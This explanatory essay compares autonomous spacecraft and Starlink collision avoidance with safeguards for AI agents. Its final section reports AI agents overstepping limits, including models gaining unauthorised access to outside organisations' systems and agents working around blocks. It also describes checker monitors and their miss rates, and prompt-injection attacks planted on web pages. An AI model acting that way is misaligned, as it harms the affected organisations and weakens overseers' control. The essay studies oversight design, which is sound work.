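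NASA's *Fault Management Peer Review* (2013) describes how engineers planned for Parker to handle a tilt. Small sensors near the edge of the shadow would detect sunlight first, and the control software would try to turn the spacecraft back without interrupting its work. If the sunlight reached further, the spacecraft would enter a safe mode, in which it still has to steer, cool itself and adjust its panels.

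To prepare these responses, engineers examined how each part could fail and whether that failure could expose the spacecraft to the Sun. This method covers one failure at a time, so it can't reveal dangerous combinations. The team also worked backwards from each harmful effect to everything that might cause it.

The mission's early orbits were a rehearsal for its closest passes. Two days after its first Venus flyby, the spacecraft began to tilt its panels by itself as they warmed, according to NASA's *In First for a Spacecraft, Parker Solar Probe Autonomously Manages Heat Load*. Its first pass took it to 35.7 solar radii from the Sun's centre. Further Venus flybys lowered this in steps to 9.86, where sunlight is 13 times stronger than on the first pass. The spacecraft first went that close on its 22nd pass, on 24 December 2024. Eight days later it confirmed that its systems were healthy,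 according to Buckley's *Parker Solar Probe reports healthy status after solar encounter* (2025). Starlust's *NASA's Parker Solar Probe gathers data from Sun's corona again* (2026) reports that it completed its 27th pass in March 2026, after about a month out of contact.

### Why managers accepted these functions

Frost wrote that missions accept autonomous software mainly when it makes the mission possible or saves it. In those cases the benefit is easy to see. Suppose, with invented figures, that navigation software has a 5% chance of failing and ruining a mission. If controllers on Earth could steer a spacecraft into a comet only 20% of the time, the software raises the chance of success to 95%. If a rover already works well without the software, the same 5% risk is worth taking only if the software adds more than 5.3% to the rover's science. Onboard planners are usually closer to the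 rover case, because the mission would work without them.

The impact software was also easier to test because it had a single aim, and a simulated DART either hit Dimorphos or missed. The most detailed simulations took up to 12 hours to reproduce the last four hours of flight, and the team usually ran about 300 at once, so it could simulate 10,000 approaches in less than three weeks. If all 10,000 hit, engineers could be 95% confident that the chance of a miss was below 0.03%, provided the simulation was realistic. At the same speed, 10,000 simulations of a planner running for a year would take a century.

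The short duration also limited the damage an error could do. DART and Deep Impact's probe would be destroyed even if they succeeded, so a mistake could ruin the experiment but not years of later work. Parker's managers had more to lose, but they accepted the software because the spacecraft could not survive near the Sun without it. They limited it mostly to keeping the spacecraft alive.

None of these spacecraft received general authority to pursue its mission. DART could not choose another asteroid, and Parker cannot decide to skip a dangerous orbit. Amini and colleagues write that engineers could model and supervise AutoNav's decisions well enough to trust them.

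### Long silences

Some planned missions will regularly lose contact with Earth while they have varied work to do. Dragonfly is a car-sized rotorcraft that NASA plans to launch in 2028 and land on Titan in 2034. Titan rotates about every 16 Earth days, and Dragonfly will have no orbiter to relay its signals, so it will lose contact for about eight days at a time while Earth is below the horizon. Even when Earth is in view, Dragonfly's slow radio link will limit how many detailed pictures people can use to plan a route.

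Dragonfly can wait on the ground during the long night, but not in the air, so its software has to control the flight, avoid hazards and land. The designers kept people involved in choosing landing sites. Dragonfly can fly over a possible site, photograph it and return to known ground. The team can then study the pictures for days before approving a landing there.

A mission can need autonomy even when it is close to Earth. Amini and colleagues describe Intrepid, a proposed rover that would cover 1,800 km of the Moon in four years and place its instruments on the ground hundreds of times. To stay on schedule, people could intervene no more than once every 6 to 16 km, or about every 5 to 13 days at the rover's average speed. A signal reaches the Moon in little more than a second, so the need for autonomy comes from the schedule rather than the distance. Intrepid would also have to make many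 kinds of decision, which makes it a harder case for delegation than DART.

Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is the most distant spacecraft. It is due to be one light-day (25.9 billion km) from Earth in November 2026, when a signal and its reply will take two days in total. The spacecraft still relies on fault protection designed in the 1970s.

In October 2024, engineers told Voyager 1 to switch on a heater. The command triggered the spacecraft's fault protection, which lowered its data rate. A day later the signal seemed to stop. The fault protection had switched off the main transmitter and turned on a weaker one that Voyager 1 had not used since 1981. Engineers searched for the faint signal and found it on 22 October. The old software had kept the spacecraft safe and in contact, but people had to diagnose the problem.

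Voyager 1 can usually wait two days for an answer from Earth because little around it changes quickly. Perseverance had to make far more decisions for itself when it landed, even though it was more than a hundred times closer to Earth.

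## Why do large satellite constellations avoid collisions on their own?

SpaceX lets the satellites in Starlink, its internet network, decide when to dodge another object, mainly because there are so many. The public catalogue Celestrak listed 11,110 Starlink satellites on 7 October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*. People could in principle approve every move, because the satellites orbit only about 500 km up and a command can reach one overhead in about two milliseconds.

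### From a tracked object to a manoeuvre

Radars and telescopes track satellites and the larger pieces of debris. Many operators also share ephemerides, which are predictions of where their own satellites will go. Screening software compares the predicted paths and warns of close passes, giving the time, the expected miss distance and the uncertainty in each position.

The operator, or the satellite itself, then calculates the probability of a collision. A simplified formula is

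*P* ≈ (*R*² / 2σ²) × exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

where *R* is the combined radius of the two objects, *d* is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the uncertainty in their relative position. If two satellites with a combined radius of 10 metres should pass 500 metres apart, and the uncertainty is 200 metres, the probability is about 1 in 18,000.

If the probability of a collision exceeds a threshold, the satellite slightly changes its speed. A change of one centimetre per second shifts it by about 170 metres after one 95-minute orbit and by about 510 metres after three, so an earlier warning allows a smaller change that uses less fuel. The operator then publishes the new path, and the screening starts again, because the manoeuvre can create a close pass with another object.

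Operators choose their own thresholds. According to NASA, they often ask for warnings at probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, or lower. In its half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), SpaceX (2026) calls 1 in 10,000 the industry standard and gives its own threshold as 3 in 10 million. In the example above, a satellite would stay on course under the industry standard but dodge under SpaceX's threshold.

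To see how much extra work the lower threshold creates, take an invented fleet that has 100 predicted passes within 1 km each month, with passes further out equally dense. The same formula gives these results:

| Uncertainty in position | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Threshold of 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | Dodge anything within 450 metres: 20 manoeuvres a month | Dodge anything within 817 metres: 67 a month |
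| 1 km | Never dodge | Dodge anything within 3.2 km: about 1,020 a month |

With good data, the stricter threshold more than triples the number of manoeuvres. With poor data, the industry threshold never triggers a manoeuvre, even for a predicted direct hit, because the calculated probability cannot exceed 1 in 20,000. The stricter threshold still protects the satellite, but requires 15 times as many manoeuvres as it would with good data.

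### Starlink's figures

According to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, SpaceX's satellites receive public warnings and the company's own tracking data, and onboard software decides when to manoeuvre and calculates the burn without human involvement. This is closest to E3 on the European scale, since people have defined what triggers a manoeuvre and what type of response follows. Other operators can reach SpaceX's collision-avoidance staff at any hour.

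| Six months to the end of | Starlink manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The number of Starlink collision-avoidance maneuvers nearly tripled in the first half of 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). But de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for maneuvering, so the increase is a poor measure of how crowded the orbits had become.

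In the latest total, first-generation satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres and second-generation ones made 142,015. SpaceX puts the yearly averages at 36 and 46 per satellite, respectively, which implies an average fleet of about 9,800 satellites. Each satellite therefore made about 21 manoeuvres in six months on average, or one every eight or nine days.

The 39% rise between the last two periods is harder to explain, because SpaceX used the same probability threshold in both and the fleet grew by much less than 39%. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, expects such increases because doubling the satellites in a layer of orbit roughly quadruples the pairs that could meet (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). SpaceX also applies miss-distance criteria that it doesn't describe, and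 a change in those could account for some of the rise.

### Why people do not approve each manoeuvre

The Starlink fleet made about 1,140 manoeuvres a day in the latest period, or one every 76 seconds. If a person spent 15 minutes checking each one, the checks would take 285 hours a day and require about 50 full-time staff. At $200,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year, which SpaceX could afford. But the company wants up to 100,000 satellites, and even if each one manoeuvred no more often than today, checking them would require about 500 staff.

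Those reviewers would also add little. A warning at SpaceX's threshold means a 1 in 3.3 million chance of collision. If every warning carried that risk, the staff would approve manoeuvres for eight years, on average, before approving one that prevented a crash. They could not learn from experience which warnings were serious, and would probably get used to pressing "approve". The decision requires comparing two numbers, which software can do more consistently than a tired person.

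SpaceX gives speed as another reason. On 1 October 2025, one of its Starlink satellites was due to pass about 9 km from another operator's satellite. Four and a half hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without warning, and the predicted distance fell to 57 metres. SpaceX detected the change within an hour, and the Starlink satellite moved to increase the distance to 1 km. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, which describes the tracking system involved, suggests that the response might have failed if it had required human approval. On SpaceX's own timeline, though, a 15-minute check would have fitted easily, whereas a slow approval process or a long queue of other warnings could have used up the time.

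### Who should move?

If two satellites are due to pass 100 metres apart and both climb by 500 metres, they will still pass 100 metres apart. Each operator therefore needs to know whether the other plans to move its satellite, even when avoidance is automatic.

In September 2019, ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of a Starlink satellite. The two teams had exchanged messages days earlier, when the collision risk was still low. The risk later rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, but SpaceX said that a bug in its paging system had kept its operator from seeing the later messages. The Space Review noted at the time that there were no clear rules for which of two manoeuvrable satellites should move and use fuel.

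In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would move and NASA's spacecraft would normally hold their course, so that the two would not steer into each other while trying to avoid a collision. NASA's small Starling satellites, which also steer themselves, have since taken part in a coordination experiment with Starlink.

China had no such agreement. It complained to the United Nations in December 2021 that its crewed space station had dodged Starlink satellites twice that year. Mediasat's *Китайські супутники та сміття виснажують апарати Starlink на орбіті* (2026) also mentions the complaint. China said one satellite had been manoeuvring continuously and that it did not know what the satellite would do next. The United States replied that neither approach had met its criteria for an emergency warning. Both accounts could be true, because a crewed station has good reason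 to move at a level of risk that another operator would ignore.

SpaceX now moves its own satellites in most cases. When another satellite crosses Starlink's altitude, the two operators typically agree that the other operator may act early and that SpaceX takes responsibility closer to the encounter. If the other operator does nothing, SpaceX can still move its satellite. Outside these arrangements, SpaceX counted fewer than 20 manoeuvres by others on Starlink's behalf in the latest six months, though it says such manoeuvres are difficult to count accurately.

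### Satellites that move without warning

SpaceX now complains about other operators much as China complained about Starlink. On 12 December 2025, a satellite newly launched by the Chinese company CAS Space passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite. Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink engineering, said that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of satellites already in orbit. CAS Space replied that it chooses launch times to avoid known objects and that the approach came nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, according to The Independent's *Starlink and Chinese satellites narrowly miss each other*. Both companies may have followed their own procedures. Required launch checks end before the military's tracking service has catalogued the new satellites, and SpaceX says this gap can last from a day to several weeks.

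In August 2026 a Starlink satellite had only 30 minutes' notice that another satellite had changed course, too little time to use its engine. It turned edge-on to present the smallest possible target, and the two passed 134 metres apart, SpaceX reported on 6 October. Tesla Mag reports that Starlink encountered about 650 manoeuvring satellites from other operators in 2026, and that only about half of them shared their planned paths. Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close passes within four hours of an unannounced manoeuvre. Most may not have been dangerous, but Starlink would have lacked the information to avoid any that were.

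These accounts come mainly from SpaceX, and others sometimes dispute them. For example, SpaceX reported that a spacecraft from the Japanese company Astroscale had manoeuvred without notice, but Astroscale said it had given notice and followed Japanese guidelines, according to TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025*.

According to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches*, Nicolls told a congress in Turkey in October 2026 that no global treaty or standard requires operators to share positions and manoeuvres. New coordination has therefore come mostly through voluntary services. SpaceX offers free screening that usually takes less than a minute. The US government has been building a civil system, TraCSS, which by May 2025 could return results to test users in two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space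 Commerce's *Space Commerce Highlights OSC Newsletter May 2025* (2025). The military's service runs checks every eight hours.

Faster screening helps only if operators supply good data. Some treat their planned manoeuvres as commercial secrets, and others lack their government's permission to share them. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, would rather keep large constellations at separate altitudes. He acknowledges that whoever reached an altitude first would then keep everyone else out.

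### Cheap satellites in a shared orbit

Managers of a flagship mission fear losing a spacecraft they can't replace. By contrast, SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026) reports that SpaceX brought down 260 satellites in that period and retires some that still work because it expects their parts to become unreliable. In the break-even calculation used earlier for NASA's missions, each Starlink satellite puts little value at risk, while automation saves the work of a large staff.

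False alarms do less harm to Starlink than they would have done to Hitomi. A needless dodge uses some fuel, so SpaceX can accept a threshold at which almost every manoeuvre turns out to have been unnecessary. Sgobba objects that satellites often shorten their working lives by "dodging ghosts", because changes in air drag make their paths hard to predict.

SpaceX's collision-avoidance software also gets far more use in flight than the autonomy software on any flagship mission. It makes more manoeuvres in a day than the total number of Martian days on which Perseverance's planner had run by the end of 2025. SpaceX can correct a flaw across the fleet with an update, but a bad update could introduce a flaw into thousands of satellites at once.

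The price of a satellite doesn't include the harm that a collision would do to others. A collision could scatter thousands of fragments, which would endanger every spacecraft that crossed their orbits. SpaceX would suffer much of that harm itself, since it owns about two-thirds of the active satellites in low orbit. A company with a single satellite has much less to lose from debris and so less reason to share its plans.

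SpaceX has reduced the possible damage by flying lower, where air drag brings dead satellites down sooner. By October 2026 its working fleet was below 500 km, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX chiede agli operatori di condividere i dati dei satelliti*. SpaceX estimated that a satellite that failed in June at about 462 km would fall out of orbit in roughly ten months. A violent collision could still throw fragments into higher orbits, where they would last longer.

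### Does the absence of a collision prove safety?

Starlink made about 551,000 manoeuvres in the two years to May 2026, and nobody has reported a collision between a working Starlink satellite and another tracked object. That record puts the 95% upper limit on the collision risk at about 1 in 184,000 per manoeuvre. At the latest rate of manoeuvres, a risk at that limit would mean two collisions a year.

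Lewis expects a collision eventually. He estimates that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, and that Starlink could reach a million manoeuvres in total by June 2027. Together, these figures imply a 63% chance of at least one collision over that million. But Starlink's threshold for manoeuvring is 3 in 10 million, so a satellite left with a risk of one in a million should dodge again if it has time. If each manoeuvre left a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, the chance of at least one collision would be 26%. In the October 2025 case, SpaceX said the manoeuvre had reduced the risk to zero.

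The number of manoeuvres is also a poor measure of success. If the collision probability had been right at the threshold for all 207,152 manoeuvres in the latest period, they would have prevented only 0.06 collisions on average. Many of the probabilities were probably higher, but SpaceX doesn't publish their distribution.

SpaceX's report lists 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as planned. The company attributes 19 to poor or late predictions about the other object and three to an outage of the public warning service. It blames none on the onboard software's decisions. Data was also the weak point in several of the losses described earlier.

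Other trackers could check those data without waiting for a crash. SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted paths every hour, so trackers could compare each prediction with where the satellite went. If satellites stray outside their stated uncertainty more often than they should, the calculated collision probabilities are wrong too. These checks would produce evidence every day, but they would cover the other object in a close pass only if its operator also shared a prediction.

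## Which of these safeguards carry over to AI agents?

Starlink's satellites make too many manoeuvres for people to check each one usefully, and people who use AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by running programs, sending emails or changing database records. A programmer who approves each of the agent's actions may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

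Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them, an argument similar to the one advocates of spacecraft autonomy make. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work went from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The growth was steady across model releases, so users' growing trust may explain part of it. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, and longer stretches of work don't show that the agent works safely.

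Several researchers have compared AI agents with older safety-critical machines. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: a system should behave consistently, cope with disturbances, recognise when it is likely to fail, and limit the harm when it does. *GURU* (2026) finds that work on both aircraft and spacecraft puts learning software behind an independently designed monitor, with hard limits and a human supervisor, though some of that work is still research or draft standards. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such methods to language models, whose failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware. The comparison of individual safeguards below goes further than these papers, and is an inference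 except where a source is cited.

### Limits the agent cannot change

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. It gets 100 requests a day, averaging $30. The shop could put its limits in the agent's instructions, but the agent might misread them. Gradient Flow's *Nine Practical Rules for Agents Doing Real Work*, a newsletter article for developers, advises putting hard limits in ordinary software instead. The shop's payment program therefore refuses:

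- any refund larger than the customer's original payment;
- any refund above $75 that a person has not approved;
- any refund that would take the day's total above $5,000.

These limits work like flight rules because a program can check them without judging the agent's reasons. If a bad update makes the agent approve every request, the shop loses at most $5,000 a day.

The limits would not catch a $40 refund to a customer who isn't owed one, just as a range check misses a rover command whose value is wrong but within the permitted range. Wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violation when Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models in simulated customer service.

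Other limits require judgement. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model checks the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this checker receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to influence its decision. The checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

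This makes the checker more like a human reviewer than a flight rule. It may also miss the same problems the agent misses, since both are language models from the same company. DART had a similar weakness, because its collision-avoidance software used the same bad data as its guidance software.

### Rehearsal and the open internet

JPL ran the AI-planned Perseverance drives through a virtual rover before sending them to Mars. Developers test agents in a similar way, with simulated customers and databases. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time. Most agents handled the tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

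The customer-service test had only 26 usable tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. Even if an agent completed all 130 runs without a violation, its true violation rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, or about two of the shop's requests a day. The uncertainty is larger than this figure suggests, because repeated runs of the same task provide less information than runs of different tasks.

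The shop could improve on this by replaying thousands of its old requests, as Perseverance's team replayed old Martian days. Replays would be fairly realistic because the agent only reads messages and looks up orders. No simulator can be as realistic for an agent that browses the open internet, because it will find pages that did not exist during testing.

Some of those pages contain instructions planted to hijack agents, and the people who write them can study the safeguards and try again. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company tried 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. If each of the 72 counts as one independent test, up to 4% of new attacks might still work.

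Tests can also miss problems that come from the agent itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by employees revealed failures that tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions before restoring limited access.

### Is it safe to stop?

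Safe mode suits a spacecraft that can wait for help. *LeLaR* (2025) describes an AI program that controlled the orientation of InnoCube, a small satellite. If the satellite exceeded a preset limit, such as a maximum turning speed, a simple set of rules disabled the program and left the satellite idle. This was safe because InnoCube has solar panels on each of its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. A satellite with panels on only one side might run out of power in the same state.

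In auto mode, Claude Code falls back to asking the user for approval after the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the program ends instead. A single block does not stop the agent, because false alarms would then end too many long jobs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a 200-action job would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

Stopping midway through a task can also cause harm. Suppose the shop's agent has to refund a customer and then cancel the delivery. If it stops between the two steps, the customer gets both the money and the goods. The shop could link the steps so that they succeed or fail together, or let the agent finish despite a fault, as a spacecraft does during a critical engine burn.

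*A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) recommends saving checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier state after an error. This can undo changes to a database, but not a sent email. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes letting software retry a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible, but stopping the agent at once or calling a person if the task is critical and irreversible. That is a sensible default, but stopping at once can itself do damage, as the delivery example shows, so designers have to work out beforehand which half-finished states are safe.

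### Switching functions off

European standards require that ground controllers be able to disable a spacecraft's autonomous functions. Company administrators can similarly turn off Claude Code's auto mode for their whole organisation. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that would cancel the permissions of an agent that behaves suspiciously and of any agents working for it. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, the human supervisor can also override a learning agent with scripted commands.

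An agent with broad access to a computer might be able to change the settings that restrict it. Claude Code's default rules therefore require the checker to block an agent from changing its own permissions.

Turning an agent off also helps only if someone else can do its work. If the shop has dismissed its refund staff, 100 customers a day will wait while the agent is disabled, so managers will be reluctant to disable it. Perseverance's team could consider going back to its old planning method because people still knew how to use it.

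### Widening authority in stages

Perseverance's team released its planner's functions in steps and wrote down what would make the team return to an earlier step. Claude Code users tend to extend trust more informally. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 do so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

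Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It could also be that experienced users attempt harder tasks, or that people who had bad experiences stopped using the product. The figures do not show whether the agent deserved the extra trust.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want developers to write down what an agent may decide, at which levels of authority, who oversees it, and how people take back control. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's authority should shrink when the evidence gets worse. Companies can trust employees with broad powers partly because employees, unlike agents, have careers and reputations to protect.

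The shop might proceed like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft refunds for a person to approve | 300 correct decisions in a row |
| 2 | Pay refunds of up to $20 alone | 3,000 correct decisions in a row |
| 3 | Pay refunds of up to $75 alone | — |

If the agent decides every request and staff check its decisions, the first stage takes three days and can show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The second takes at least a month and can show that it is below 0.1%. Two years of using Perseverance's planner could not provide such strong evidence about dangerous failures, because the planner runs on only one rover.

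However, developers replace models within months, and a new model may fail where the old one succeeded. If the shop changes models every six months, a month of testing takes up a sixth of the time before the next change. Published comparisons go out of date even faster. When Anthropic published its tests of auto mode in August 2026, it noted that OpenAI had updated the competing product a week earlier and that the results might have changed.

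*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that established engineering methods still apply to AI, but that terms such as "repair" need new meanings. Replacing a worn part should restore a machine to its earlier condition, but retraining a model to fix one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere. Operators should therefore repeat their old tests on each new model and return it to the previous stage of autonomy until it passes.

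### Reconstructing what an agent did

JPL's engineers can rerun Perseverance's planner from recorded conditions and get the same schedule. Language models are less repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it, but the agents still gave different results on the same task. They tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order.

A log can still show what an agent did. For each refund, the shop could store the customer's message, the order record as it stood then, the amount, and the versions of the model and refund policy the agent used. An investigator could then tell whether the refund was wrong, but perhaps not why the agent paid it. Agents often write out their reasoning, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that this text does not always match what happened inside the model.

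The shop would have to keep these logs itself. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to connect the separate requests that a customer's agent sends to its models, so Anthropic may see each step but not the whole task.

### Many copies and other people's losses

NASA has one Perseverance rover, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 shops use agents that each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one shop has a failure each day. If they all come from a flaw in the shared model, nothing happens on most days, but on one day in 1,000 every shop fails at once. The average number of failures is the same, but banks and customers would find the second case much harder to handle. Tomašev and colleagues call reliance on a few models a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it could cause failures to cascade. SpaceX runs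 a similar risk when it updates its whole Starlink fleet, but it owns all the satellites and can halt the update.

A space agency bears most of the loss when its probe fails. A shop that saves money with a careless AI agent may harm other people, for instance if the agent sends one customer's address to another. The shop has less reason to prevent that than to prevent overpayments, which come out of its own money. NASA lets cheap missions take more risk with their own spacecraft but does not relax its rules on public safety for them. Companies could likewise set looser limits on how agents spend company money than on how they handle customers' data.

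### Agents that work around their limits

Perseverance's planner cannot work around a battery limit, because it only considers schedules its programmers allowed for. An agent built on a language model can look for another way to finish its task when something blocks it. This is often useful, but it can lead the agent to do things nobody authorised. When Claude Code's checker blocks an action, it also tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.

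Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of stored transcripts found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the cases are poor evidence of how often an agent with those safeguards would do this. But they show that developers can misjudge their own models. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. In a later assessment, it admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

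Limits for agents therefore need to be tested by people actively trying to defeat them, which flight rules do not require. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode this way with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were harder than normal use, so 7% is not the expected miss rate in ordinary work.

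### When caution costs more than mistakes

Spaceflight's caution would be wasteful for many agent tasks. If an agent writes a bad paragraph or breaks a program on a test computer, the user can undo the change in seconds. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, low-stakes tasks, the overhead of elaborate checks can exceed the task's value. Anthropic sampled almost a million agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, though, and the figure relies on an AI model's classifications.

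Anthropic also opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, and its data suggest that such approval often fails. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions, though they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic checker caught it 89% of the time. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the checker alone. Testers got worse over a session, catching only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

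The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also benefits if customers accept automatic checks. But the results support having people review plans and rare, serious actions rather than approve everything. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

The shop can estimate where review is worthwhile. If a check costs *r*, the agent is wrong with probability *p*, and reviewers catch a share *c* of its mistakes, a check pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds

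*r* / (*pc*)

Suppose a check takes three minutes and costs $1.50, and the agent is wrong 2% of the time. The shop should check refunds above $75 if reviewers catch every mistake, or above $150 if they catch only half. Checking all 100 refunds a day would cost $150 and prevent at most $60 in losses. On a $2.5 billion spacecraft, by contrast, spending $50,000 on a day of checks would be worthwhile if it removed even a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing the mission.
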